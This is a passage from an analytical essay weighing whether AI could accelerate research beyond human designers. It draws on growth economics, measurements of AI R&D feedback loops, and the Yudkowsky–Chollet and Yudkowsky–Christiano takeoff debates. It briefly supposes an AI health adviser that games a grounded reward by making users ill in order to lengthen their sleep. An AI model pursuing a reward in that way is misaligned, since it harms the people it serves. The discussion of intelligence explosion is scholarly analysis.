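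The order of the problems may matter as well. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues in its title. A curriculum starts with problems the model can manage and moves on to harder ones as it improves. Some arithmetic makes the idea plausible. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. Even 256 attempts give it only a 0.02 percent chance, so ordinary training would almost never have a success to learn from. If the model can instead practice each step until it is reliable, it needs only a few attempts to get a success at each stage, and it can end up solving the whole problem nearly every time. This would be a new ability by the pass@256 measure, even though the model could already take each step.

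Much of the dispute is therefore about how many attempts a model should get before a solution counts as within its ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the number has to be practical, because a model choosing tokens at random would eventually write every correct solution. Their measurements are convincing for short training runs on models of that size, and the replies give good reason to think that longer or better-organized training can go further. Yue and colleagues had themselves said that larger-scale training, better exploration and longer interaction with an environment might change the result. The language model that found the counterexample to Erdős's conjecture can't settle the question, because nobody outside OpenAI can give its pretrained version the same problem a million times.

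They also found that a model can gain new solutions through distillation. When a small model was trained on the reasoning of a stronger one, its score rose no matter how many attempts it was allowed. DeepSeek used both reinforcement learning and distillation for its V4 models. It trained separate specialists by reinforcement learning in areas such as mathematics, programming and following instructions, then trained a single model to match all of them. However, the specialists can pass on only what they have discovered, and they discover most in areas where answers can be checked automatically.

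### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, think models should get most of their training from acting in the world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that developers have used up or will soon use up most of the human data that can improve a strong model in mathematics, programming and science. They add that the most valuable discoveries can't be in that data because nobody has made them yet.

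DeepMind's AlphaProof is an example from mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years, then generated another 100 million by working with a proof checker.

Silver and Sutton want to extend this beyond fields with perfect checkers. They imagine an AI that pursues a goal over months or years and learns from what happens, as people do. An AI that gives health advice could measure the person's sleep, heart rate and activity to see whether its advice worked. An AI working on new materials could learn from the results of its experiments. They call rewards like these grounded because they come from the consequences of an action. Developers now often rely on people who judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. A rater may approve a cake recipe after reading it, while a grounded reward would depend on how the cake tastes once someone bakes it.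 Raters also can't reward an idea for merits they don't recognize.

In support, they argue that a model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. One trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics, and one trained on reasoning from 50 years ago would have used quantum mechanics. Each change required people to make predictions, do experiments and notice that the old ideas failed, so a model that only reasons as people do now would inherit whatever errors we still make. Villalobos and colleagues likewise expect that models will eventually have to learn from the real world to surpass human knowledge of it.

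The argument is sound up to a point, but experience from the world is much harder to get than experience from a simulator. Someone's health may improve for reasons unrelated to the advice, and it could take hundreds of people to tell whether the advice helped. A grounded reward can also measure the wrong thing. For example, an adviser rewarded for getting its users to sleep longer might do so by making them ill. Silver and Sutton accept that experiments take time. A new drug still needs trials that more computing power can't speed up, and they think this naturally limits how fast such an AI could improve itself.

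### Whether errors would build up

For questions where experience is slow or expensive to get, developers could instead let a model think for a long time, keep its conclusion and train it to give that conclusion straight away. Unlike retraining on an unfiltered sample, this teaches the model to reach in one step what previously took it thousands of tokens. A million copies could work on different questions for a week, and the next model could start from everything they had concluded. One reader suggested this to Byrnes in response to his doubts about continual learning. The reader argued that human knowledge also grew mainly because each generation trained the next, so it may not matter that a single model stops learning once its training ends.

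Byrnes agreed that the idea was not obviously crazy and might work for a while. But he expects some of the model's conclusions to be wrong, and training would then turn those mistakes into confident beliefs. The next round of thinking would build on those beliefs and produce more mistakes. He thinks such a model would get "dumber and dumber, not smarter and smarter" in the long run. He expects the same result whether developers update the same model or train a successor.

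Whether this happens depends on how quickly somebody catches the errors, which can multiply like the neutrons in Yudkowsky's uranium pile. Suppose each false belief leads to r more before somebody corrects it. If r is 0.8, one mistake leads to five false beliefs, counting itself (1/(1 − 0.8)). If r is 1.2, the number grows without limit. A check that stops half of the new errors would cut r from 1.2 to 0.6, which would limit the total to 2.5. So even a fairly poor verifier could turn slow decay into steady improvement, as long as it doesn't miss the same errors every time.

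Another reader supported such checks, arguing that collapse comes from training on output that nobody has selected or compared with the world. The reader expected a group of AIs doing real research to run experiments and ask people to review the results, and developers to train later models on the work that survived. The reader also agreed with Byrnes that developers should leave out the raw thinking. Giving a model all of it, in the reader's analogy, would be like handing a middle-school student the lab notebooks of a million graduate students when the student needs a textbook.

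These replies seem right about fields where checks exist, and Byrnes's worry is weaker there than he suggests. He is asking a harder question, whether models could control errors by judgment alone, as mathematicians did before proof assistants. People also lock in errors. European scholars taught Aristotle's account of falling bodies for centuries before experiments displaced it. But mathematics on the whole became more reliable over that time, so human judgment can control errors in at least one field.

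The evidence so far suggests that models judge their own work poorly. In Zhang's test with invented physics, the models usually overlooked their own errors. Copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots, so agreement among a million copies may be little more reliable than the judgment of one. Gwern sees a related danger in his daydreaming loop, since a search through enormous numbers of ideas will also find bad ones that its critic wrongly accepts. He wonders whether an outside reviewer should approve each idea before the model learns from it.

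## How fast AI could add to the stock of knowledge

Even if checking keeps errors under control and developers can put very large numbers of AI systems to work on research, knowledge may not grow proportionally faster. It did not when people expanded research in the past. The United States puts about 23 times as much effort into research as it did in the 1930s, but its productivity grows no faster. Economists describe this pattern with a simple growth law that can also be applied to AI.

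### The growth law

Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, explains the law, which we can write as

g = θ · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is the stock of useful knowledge, g is its growth rate, S is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated research. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them do the same work at the same time and a second copy of a blueprint adds no knowledge.

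The exponent β describes how much harder it gets to find new ideas as knowledge grows. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can raise A by the same percentage every year forever. If β is 1, the percentage halves each time A doubles. If β is 3.1, each doubling of A leaves the same researchers with less than an eighth of their former growth rate. β includes everything that makes new discoveries harder, such as the burden of knowledge, minus any help from old discoveries.

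Nobody can count ideas, so economists usually measure A by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that more workers and machines can't explain. This measure leaves out a lot of knowledge, such as a proof about the Riemann zeta function that nobody has yet used to produce something.

### Falling research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity, the growth obtained per unit of research effort. For the whole US economy, they divided each decade's productivity growth by research effort. They measured effort as the number of researchers that spending on research, software and other intellectual property could have hired at the pay of highly educated workers.

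In the 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the United States had fallen 41-fold since the 1930s. Most of this fall comes from a 23-fold rise in research effort, since the growth rate fell by less than half. Research productivity has halved about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

These figures also give an estimate of β. Total factor productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year while research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year, and 5 divided by 1.5 is a little over 3. The working paper gives 3.4 and the published article gives 3.1.

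β varies widely between technologies. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but doing this now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That looks like a severe case of ideas getting harder to find, yet β for chips is only about 0.2. Research productivity fell by 7 percent a year while chip density grew by 35 percent, and 7 divided by 35 is 0.2. Research on corn, soybeans and wheat has a β between 3.7 and 7.2, depending on the crop and on which research one counts. Cotton is a partial exception, since by one of the two measures its research productivity rose.

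Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that the decline may have other causes. Companies may be spending more of their research budgets on defending their market position, and governments may have neglected basic research. If these causes explain much of the decline, AI systems doing ordinary research could do better than a β of 3.1 suggests.

### A hundred times the effort

To apply the law to AI, suppose that research effort jumps to m times today's level and stays there. If knowledge now grows at a rate g0, it will at first grow at g0 · m^λ, and then more slowly as A rises. Adding up the growth over t years gives

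A(t)/A(0) = (1 + β · g0 · m^λ · t)^(1/β)

With g0 at 1 percent a year and β at 3.1, knowledge grows over ten years by these factors:

| Research effort (m) | Growth in knowledge if λ = 1 | Growth in knowledge if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 10 times | 1.58 | 1.25 |
| 100 times | 3.06 | 1.58 |
| 1,000 times | 6.37 | 2.15 |

A hundredfold effort therefore yields about three times as much knowledge after ten years if no work is duplicated. Knowledge initially grows at a rate of 100 percent a year and is 58 percent greater after the first year. But the easier discoveries are soon used up, and by the tenth year the growth rate has fallen to about 3 percent. If ideas did not get harder to find (β = 0), the same effort would multiply knowledge about 22,000-fold in ten years. Duplicated work reduces the threefold gain further. With λ at 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers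 do the work of only ten times as many.

The right-hand column is probably too pessimistic, because the data can't determine λ and β separately. Bloom and colleagues estimated β by assuming that λ is 1. If part of the extra effort was wasted on duplicated work, effective effort rose less, and ideas have not become as much harder to find as their β implies. When they tried a λ of 0.75, research productivity fell only about three-quarters as fast. With λ at 0.5, β should therefore be roughly half as large too, which raises the ten-year result from about 1.6 to 1.8.

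These results are disappointing only when compared with the hundredfold increase in effort. At a steady 1 percent a year, knowledge would take about 112 years to triple and about 46 years to grow 1.6-fold. If AI supplied a hundred times today's research effort, it could produce the same growth in ten years, even with steeply diminishing returns. But effort in this calculation includes laboratories, instruments and materials as well as thinking, so a hundred times as many AI scientists sharing today's laboratories would supply less than a hundred times the effort.

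### When knowledge raises effort

The example holds research effort fixed after the initial jump, but effort could keep growing because better AI software would add to it. If programmers make a model twice as efficient, its owner can run twice as many copies on the same chips.

Suppose effort is proportional to A^κ, where κ measures how strongly knowledge raises effort. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λκ − β). Growth speeds up without further outside input if λκ is greater than β, and slows down if λκ is less than β. The condition for speeding up resembles the condition k > 1 in Yudkowsky's uranium pile example.

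If λ and κ are both 1, the growth rate depends on A^(1 − β). With β at 0.5, each doubling of knowledge takes about 71 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into about three and a half years. With β at 1.5, each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the last, and growth slows even though the number of researchers keeps rising. The figure of 3.1 for the whole economy is far on the slow side, and the 0.2 for computer chips is on the fast side. A technology might therefore accelerate rapidly while the rest of the economy hardly speeds up.

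*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to a network of research fields in which progress in one field helps the others. For example, better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips allow more software research. Higher economic output also funds more research, which creates another loop. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single field could do so alone.

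In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assumed complete automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other fields. Growth then reached a singularity within six years, meaning that it went to infinity. No real economy can do this, so the simulation must become inaccurate before then. The six years are counted from when AI can do all software research, so they don't include the time needed to reach that point.

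In their literature review, Trammell and Korinek are more cautious about the effect of automating research alone. They find that automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would greatly raise the growth rate under a wide range of assumptions. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough without automated production.

### Work that has to wait

Taken literally, the growth law implies that, with λ at 1 and β at 3.1, about 13 million times today's research effort would double the world's productivity in ten minutes. That is absurd, because nobody could build anything in that time.

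Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that the law allows for duplicated work but mistakenly assumes that enough researchers can make progress at any speed. Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. Engineers have to find an improvement, install it and test it, usually several times over. Adding engineers doesn't remove the wait between these steps.

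Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research people or machines can usefully do at once. The limit depends on technology, such as simulators that let engineers test many designs together, or software that coordinates a team of AI agents. If this technology improves as fast as research effort grows, the usual predictions hold. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, growth still explodes but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising. Trammell says almost nobody has studied which of these cases is realistic.

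Researchers can sometimes save time by running extra experiments. Suppose a project needs four experiments in a row, each lasting three months with three possible results, and each result calls for a different follow-up. The project normally takes a year. A laboratory with enough equipment could finish in three months by running every possible follow-up at the same time, but it would need 40 experiments (1 + 3 + 9 + 27) instead of four. With ten possible results, it would need 1,111. Running the experiments at the same time doesn't work if a later one uses something an earlier one produced, such as a mouse bred for the purpose.

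In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that the outside world limits how fast innovation can happen, because some knowledge comes only from trying things out on real people and in real organizations. If a new vaccine needs two years of design and eight years of trials, an AI that designs it instantly shortens the project from ten years to eight. Benjamin Jones, the economist who described the burden of knowledge, similarly argues that if AI can do only some of the tasks in a research project, the remaining tasks are bottlenecks that limit the speed-up. Devising and testing would limit the gain from a perfect library in the same way.

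There are good replies to the bottleneck argument. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. A task is a bottleneck only as long as no machine can do it, and machines have been taking over research tasks for a long time. AI could also help build more laboratories and the robots to staff them. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that such loops could speed up society dramatically without superintelligence, over five to 20 years instead of a few months. If Byrnes is right about discernment, a better scientist also needs fewer experiments.

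These replies are convincing when equipment or skilled workers are scarce, since investment can provide more of both. They are weaker when the measurement itself takes time. To learn whether a treatment protects people for eight years, researchers have to follow patients for eight years or find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the outcome. AI might help them find such a sign, which would be a great advance, but they would have to check it against patients whose outcomes they already knew.

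### Whether AI research escapes these limits

AI research seems easier to speed up than medicine, because most of its experiments run on computers. But these experiments use a great deal of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10 percent on the final training of the models it released. If a company has ten times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips, each researcher can run only a tenth as many experiments. It is unclear whether clever researchers could make up for this by choosing better experiments. The paper cites one attempt to measure how well labor can replace computing, and the results were inconclusive.

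Chips also take longer to add than software. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, which is unusually fast for machinery, but that growth depends on factories and power plants. Local opposition in the United States helped stop at least 20 data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

Some improvements in software may be useless without more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which a model's ability is min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of its algorithms and T is the computing power used to train it. If A and T are both 10, ability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T rises too. There is evidence that past improvements helped large training runs more than small ones. But developers expected to have more chips each year, so they had good reason to look for that kind of improvement. With a fixed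 supply of chips, they might look for other kinds, and nobody knows how many they would find.

Cunningham and colleagues also expect some accelerations to fade, a pattern they call a growth spurt. Suppose a training run spends half its computing on each of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the computing needed for the whole run to 55 percent of what it was, and making it 100 times as efficient cuts it only to 50.5 percent. Someone watching only the improved process would see large gains, but the whole run could never become more than twice as efficient.

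Even a lasting acceleration in AI software might not spread far beyond it. An AI could become very good at making training runs cheaper, because a computer can check the result, while improving little at work that is harder to verify. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and consider it more likely in the near term than a broad one. But they say a narrow AI might discover something generally useful, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, and the distinction between narrow and broad would then soon matter much less.

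### Measurements so far

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the feedback loop in AI research is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. Their condition is that the following product must exceed 1:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from better software)

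They take the return to research to be about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The ECI rises by about 6.5 points when software becomes about 2.7 times as efficient, so each point must raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

There is very little evidence about how much engineers' productivity rises with each point. The estimate starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. One influential trial had found that it slowed experienced programmers down. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9 percent per point, so the product is about 0.56.

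Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating by itself. Even so, if companies kept adding people and chips at a steady rate, a feedback loop with a product of 0.56 would eventually make software progress about 2.3 times as fast as it would be with no loop (1/(1 − 0.56)).

That is probably too high. The fourfold figure is a self-assessment, and Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely overstates the gain. It also describes only people's work, which is one input to research. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If so, making researchers four times as productive multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6 (4^(1/3)). The gain per point is then about 3 percent, and the loop would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

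This may explain how Anthropic could report large gains for its staff and yet say in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its progress attributable to AI. Both statements are the company's own judgments, and they don't contradict each other.

The 9 percent could also be too low for the newest models, because it is an average over 16 points and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have been worth about 17 percent, above the threshold. In a research note published through METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

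Other figures that AI companies have published about themselves show increases. Cunningham and colleagues report, from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, that the company's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart described by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from near zero in February to about $600 in late August.

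Most of these figures measure how much researchers use AI or how much code they produce, not how much they discover. Code can be longer than it needs to be, and a company may spend heavily on AI because it expects a benefit later. The comparison of research decisions comes closer to measuring discovery, but Anthropic was testing its own model.

METR ran a more direct test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. METR estimated, with a good deal of uncertainty, that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent gain, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, with most of that time spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had refined through 78 records. The models made only small contributions,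 while $10,000 would pay for a gain of about 4 percent at the human rate.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent in research to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot can quickly pick the apples within its reach, but then it has little left to do. By the 78th record, human contestants had probably found most of the easy improvements. A model might therefore do much better on software that few people have tried to improve, but its first results there would be a poor guide to how long the gains will last.

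## Whether the gap between design and evolution would repeat between AI and human designers

Estimates of how fast AI research is accelerating are still too imprecise to show how far AI might outpace human designers. The enormous lead that human designers gained over natural selection is a partial guide, because only some of its causes could operate again.

### What changed, and what could change again

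| | Natural selection | Human designers | AI designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where learning accumulates | Genes | Brains, writing, tools and institutions | The same written record, plus model weights that developers can copy exactly |
| How much survives a generation | The genes, but almost nothing that an animal learns | A small part of what people learn | Whatever developers decide to keep |
| Where new variants come from | Mutation and recombination | Reasoning, accidents and copying errors | Reasoning, plus very large numbers of attempts |
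| What tests them | Survival and reproduction | Judgment, calculation and experiment | Judgment, calculation and experiment |
| How long a cycle takes | One generation, about 25 years in humans | Minutes for a calculation, years for a drug trial | Seconds for a program, years for a drug trial |

Testing changed a great deal when design passed from evolution to humans, but it would change little if design passed from humans to AI. Natural selection can reject a bad wing only when the animal that has it dies or leaves fewer young, whereas an engineer can reject one with a page of calculations. An AI engineer would use the same calculations and wind tunnels as a human and get the same results. Automatic verifiers make testing quicker, but human engineers can run them too.

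Similarly, people and AI models can both aim at a goal when they produce new variants, whereas mutations happen without regard to what an animal needs. A model has an advantage over people here only if it aims better or can make many more attempts.

AI systems could keep more of what each generation learns than human culture does. Pope assumed that culture keeps 1 part in 10,000, so a system that kept everything would retain 10,000 times as much. Most of the extra learning wouldn't be worth keeping, because it repeats what other people know. The exceptions are things like a retiring glassblower's skill or a failed experiment that nobody wrote up. It is unclear how much of the extra learning they make up.

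A cycle of design could also get much shorter, but only where nothing outside a computer has to happen before the next attempt.

*Limits to Learning*, a forum essay that builds on Henrich's work, describes imitation as the fastest way to learn, because someone else has already done the trial and error. A learner who has imitated everything available has to return to trial and error, which is slower. The essay treats pretraining as the machine version of imitation. On this view, a language model that has read the written record must go back to trial and error too, though it might do this faster than people if it reasons better or can try things more quickly.

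### Knowledge and reasoning as sources of speed

According to step 1 of the four-step argument, human designers are faster than evolution mostly because of accumulated knowledge. If that is right, a model with the same knowledge would match their speed but not exceed it. But if much of the human lead came from foresight and reasoning, a model that reasons better than people could open a new gap between AI and human designers.

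François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, attributed human ability mainly to accumulated knowledge in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. In a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he says that most human intelligence resides in civilization and that our environment, not our brain, now holds us back. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language with fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Chollet also notes that people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power or solve the major outstanding problems. He expects civilization as a whole to produce superhuman AI, but he doesn't think such an AI could build a better one alone, any more than a single person could.

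*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes "intelligence", an individual's mental capacity, from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems, for example with technology. Chollet claims that human progress has mostly been progress in techne.

Henrich gives evidence for a similar view in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Joseph Henrich* (2025). Neanderthals had larger brains than the people who replaced them, and human brains have shrunk over the past 10,000 years while technology advanced. When researchers asked Hadza bow makers in Tanzania about their bows, the makers understood some of the mechanics but couldn't say what would happen with a different kind of wood, because they had only ever made the kind of bow they had learned to make.

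The shrinking brains are weak evidence. Henrich himself puts the correlation between brain size and IQ at only about 0.24, so size accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in IQ. The bows are better evidence, since they show that a design can be very good even if its makers couldn't have worked it out themselves.

But this way of finding good designs is slow. Henrich says that cultural evolution works much like natural selection, and that a practice with a small benefit might take a thousand years to spread. People in South America developed a long procedure for removing the cyanide from bitter cassava, a root crop. When the plant reached Africa, people there began eating it without the full procedure and became ill. Copying healthier neighbors may eventually solve a problem like that, but to reach the Moon so soon after the first airplane, engineers had to calculate how rockets would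 behave before building them.

In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that Chollet's reasoning would also have ruled out humans. A chimpanzee is one part of a larger system too, and the cleverest chimpanzees' failure to build rockets is no evidence about whether people can.

He also thinks that comparing Einstein with an average person reveals little about what a different kind of mind could do. Suppose a complex mental ability needs ten genes, each of which half the population carries. Only about one person in 1,000 would have all ten, which is too rare for selection to favor the separate genes much. Complex mental machinery must therefore be nearly universal within a species, so Einstein's brain was built much like everyone else's.

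Yudkowsky's best point is that "human civilization taught itself" and "we didn't learn from aliens." Even if accumulated knowledge explains why human designers are fast, we still have to explain how people accumulated it, and reasoning must be a large part of the answer. A sufficiently general AI might then teach itself to reason and do research better than people, much as AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go.

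The comparison with Go is weaker. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a forum essay by an engineer, points out that Go programs learn from far more games than a person could play. Someone who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000, while AlphaGo Zero needed 4.9 million to beat the older program. Go also has a perfect simulator, which a chemistry laboratory lacks.

One of Yudkowsky's other examples supports Chollet. He imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in 1517, who wouldn't recognize it as a way to cool a house because nobody then knew how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure. But people in 1517 had the same brains we have, and a few physics lessons would have been enough for them to understand the design. A language model is trained on the same physics we learn, so it doesn't have this kind of advantage over us.

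People inherit much of how they reason by learning methods such as algebra and the controlled experiment from the previous generation. This helps explain how design became so much faster over the past few centuries without any comparable change in the brain. Step 1 is therefore a good explanation of why modern engineers outpace ancient ones. But because the brain's basic structure stayed the same throughout that period, the step is a poor guide to what a better brain would add.

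Even if human designers are faster than evolution mainly because they reason, the size of their lead would not carry over to AI designers. Humans have foresight and natural selection has none, whereas an AI would only have more foresight than humans. Someone who takes off a blindfold can cross a strange room much faster, but better eyesight after that makes little difference. Extra foresight may help more in design than better eyesight does in crossing a room, but we can't learn whether it does from the comparison with evolution.

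### What evolution was selecting for

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a different reason to doubt that the jump would repeat. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the ability to accumulate culture. Simple changes might have made them much better at all of these, but selection would not have favored such changes until they also helped individuals to reproduce. Once they did, human abilities rose abruptly. AI developers are always trying to make their systems more useful, so they should find comparable changes early and progress should be smoother.

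In a written debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky responded that evolution never selected humans for building nuclear power plants either. It selected them for things like chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, and the same brains turned out to be general enough for nuclear physics. He adds that no chimpanzees got even 10 percent of the way to the Moon, and concludes that a fairly small change to something like a chimpanzee can add a huge range of abilities at once. He takes this as a fact about which minds are possible, one that would remain true whatever developers select for.

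This shows such a jump is possible, but AI developers might still approach it through many intermediate systems, each useful enough to sell. Yudkowsky accepts that today's methods have gone somewhat further in that direction than evolution did. The models of 2021 already handled a wide range of tasks, though he considered them less deeply general than a chimpanzee.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* examines two claims that Christiano's argument needs. It gives a 50 percent chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent chance that developers will keep pursuing every simple, powerful change to their AIs. If the two claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 15 percent. These are rough personal guesses, but there are good reasons for the 30 percent estimate. Researchers largely dismissed neural networks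 for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their book *Perceptrons*. Developers may also know which ability they want but have no way to measure it.

That last problem connects Christiano's argument to verifiers. Developers can easily reward a model for writing programs that pass their tests, but not easily for choosing a research question that will still look worthwhile in ten years. If good research depends on such judgment, developers are selecting for research ability only indirectly, much as evolution did. A better training method might then bring a large, sudden improvement. This is speculative, but the human precedent is more relevant here than anywhere else in the comparison.

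Christiano's argument is about how abruptly AI would take off, and he does not deny that it will go far. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, roughly six times the recent rate.

### Running faster

AI systems also have advantages that don't come from anything they have read, such as the ability to run faster than a brain. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times as fast while their computers stayed the same, progress would still be perhaps 50 times as fast.

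If a project alternated between thinking and waiting for results, this guess would mean that waiting now takes up only about 2 percent of the time. The same researchers would speed the project up about fivefold if waiting took up 20 percent, and about twofold if it took up half. Yudkowsky expects the faster researchers to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner. That is often possible in software but harder in a laboratory, because human cells take about a day to divide however small the dish.

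An AI that redesigns itself must also wait for its successor to finish training. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* uses this wait to argue against an intelligence explosion within hours or days. Suppose each new level of ability needs ten times as much computing as the last, and the AI can't get more chips. If the first training run takes a day, the next takes ten days and the one after that more than three months. A much more efficient training method would shorten the wait, but the essay considers a sudden large improvement unlikely because evolution and AI researchers have both searched widely and ended up with similar methods.

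Yudkowsky generally answers arguments of this kind by saying that a limit can exist and still be very high. His example is a supernova, which has a finite temperature but would still kill someone in a fireproof suit. This is fair, so we have to estimate each limit separately. The limit could be far above human speed for software, but it is much lower for a vaccine because the trial takes as long as ever.

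### Copying a trained mind

*What fully automated firms will look like*, by Patel, argues that people pay too much attention to how clever one AI will be and too little to what a company could do with copies of it. Patel is only 25 percent sure of this picture, which assumes AI that can do almost anything a person can. A company that wants another excellent engineer now has to find one or spend years training one. It could run as many copies of an excellent AI engineer as its chips allow, and could also copy a whole team that worked well together.

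Copying an AI saves the time spent on education. If people study until 25 and work until 65, removing their education would give them about 1.6 times as many working years. The larger gain is that every copy could be as good as the best one. Patel adds that a company could afford to train that one very thoroughly. If it spent $100 million on extra training and ran a million copies, that would cost $100 per copy.

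Copying a model also preserves skill that nobody has put into words, such as the know-how that the laser builders Harry Collins studied had to learn from one another. If a model controlling a robot learned to build the laser, every copy could immediately do it too, without anyone explaining how. The model would still have to learn the skill first, probably through many failed attempts at a real workbench. In a laboratory science, copying therefore avoids having to relearn a technique, but it doesn't make an experiment finish sooner.

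This is compatible with Pope's claim that AI has already had its jump from culture. Patel had explained that claim approvingly a month earlier in Clearer Thinking's *Human evolution and AI evolution (with Dwarkesh Patel)* (2024). Pope compares AI training with evolution and finds no comparable waste left to remove, while Patel compares AI workers with human workers, who take much of their skill with them when they retire.

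### Pooling what the copies learn

Copies of an AI model can also combine what they learn separately. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has called this a basic advantage of digital minds. Two copies with identical weights can learn from different data, and a program can average the changes to their weights so that each gains from what the other learned. People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections. They have to use language, and at Claude Shannon's estimate of one bit per letter, a sentence of 100 letters carries only about 100 bits, while the changes to a trillion-parameter model involve up to a trillion numbers.

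Developers already use this kind of averaging when they train one model on thousands of chips, but they don't yet routinely use it to combine what copies of a model learn on the job. Patel imagines a central AI that sends out specialized copies and takes back what they learn, much as Tesla trains its driving software on recordings from millions of cars.

Pooling results might help a laboratory science more than speed does, because it can reduce the number of experiments. Suppose 100 laboratories are working on the same problem, and each tries the same 20 dead ends before finding something that works. Together they run 2,000 failed experiments. If every laboratory learned of each failure immediately, 20 would have been enough, though each would still take as long as before. Human scientists could share their failures too, but they rarely publish them, and nobody has time to read thousands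 of such reports.

In the same interview, Henrich agreed that AI had great potential to enlarge what he calls the collective brain, the network of people whose ideas reach one another. He said he had no strong opinions, but he raised several doubts. Many inventions began as copying errors, which exact copying would eliminate. Others come from chance meetings. He mentioned a Silicon Valley study that found companies cite each other's patents more when their employees go to the same coffee shops. Wars, pandemics and bad weather also force societies to try new things, and he would worry about a system too uniform to produce surprises. A practice copied perfectly from a successful company might also fail ten years later because conditions had changed.

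Developers could respond by keeping many different versions of a model and deliberately adding variation. But the more the versions differ, the less they can use the advantage Hinton describes, because averaging weights works well only while the copies remain similar. Models that have developed in very different directions would have to go back to exchanging text or training on one another's outputs.

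Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online, led by four strong players. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that human brains combine very inefficiently, because speech conveys so little information. If he is right, a group of AIs that could share their thoughts directly might gain more from additional members than a group of people does. But a single game is weak evidence, and Kasparov may have won because he was better than anyone on the other side.

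### Which claims can do without the analogy

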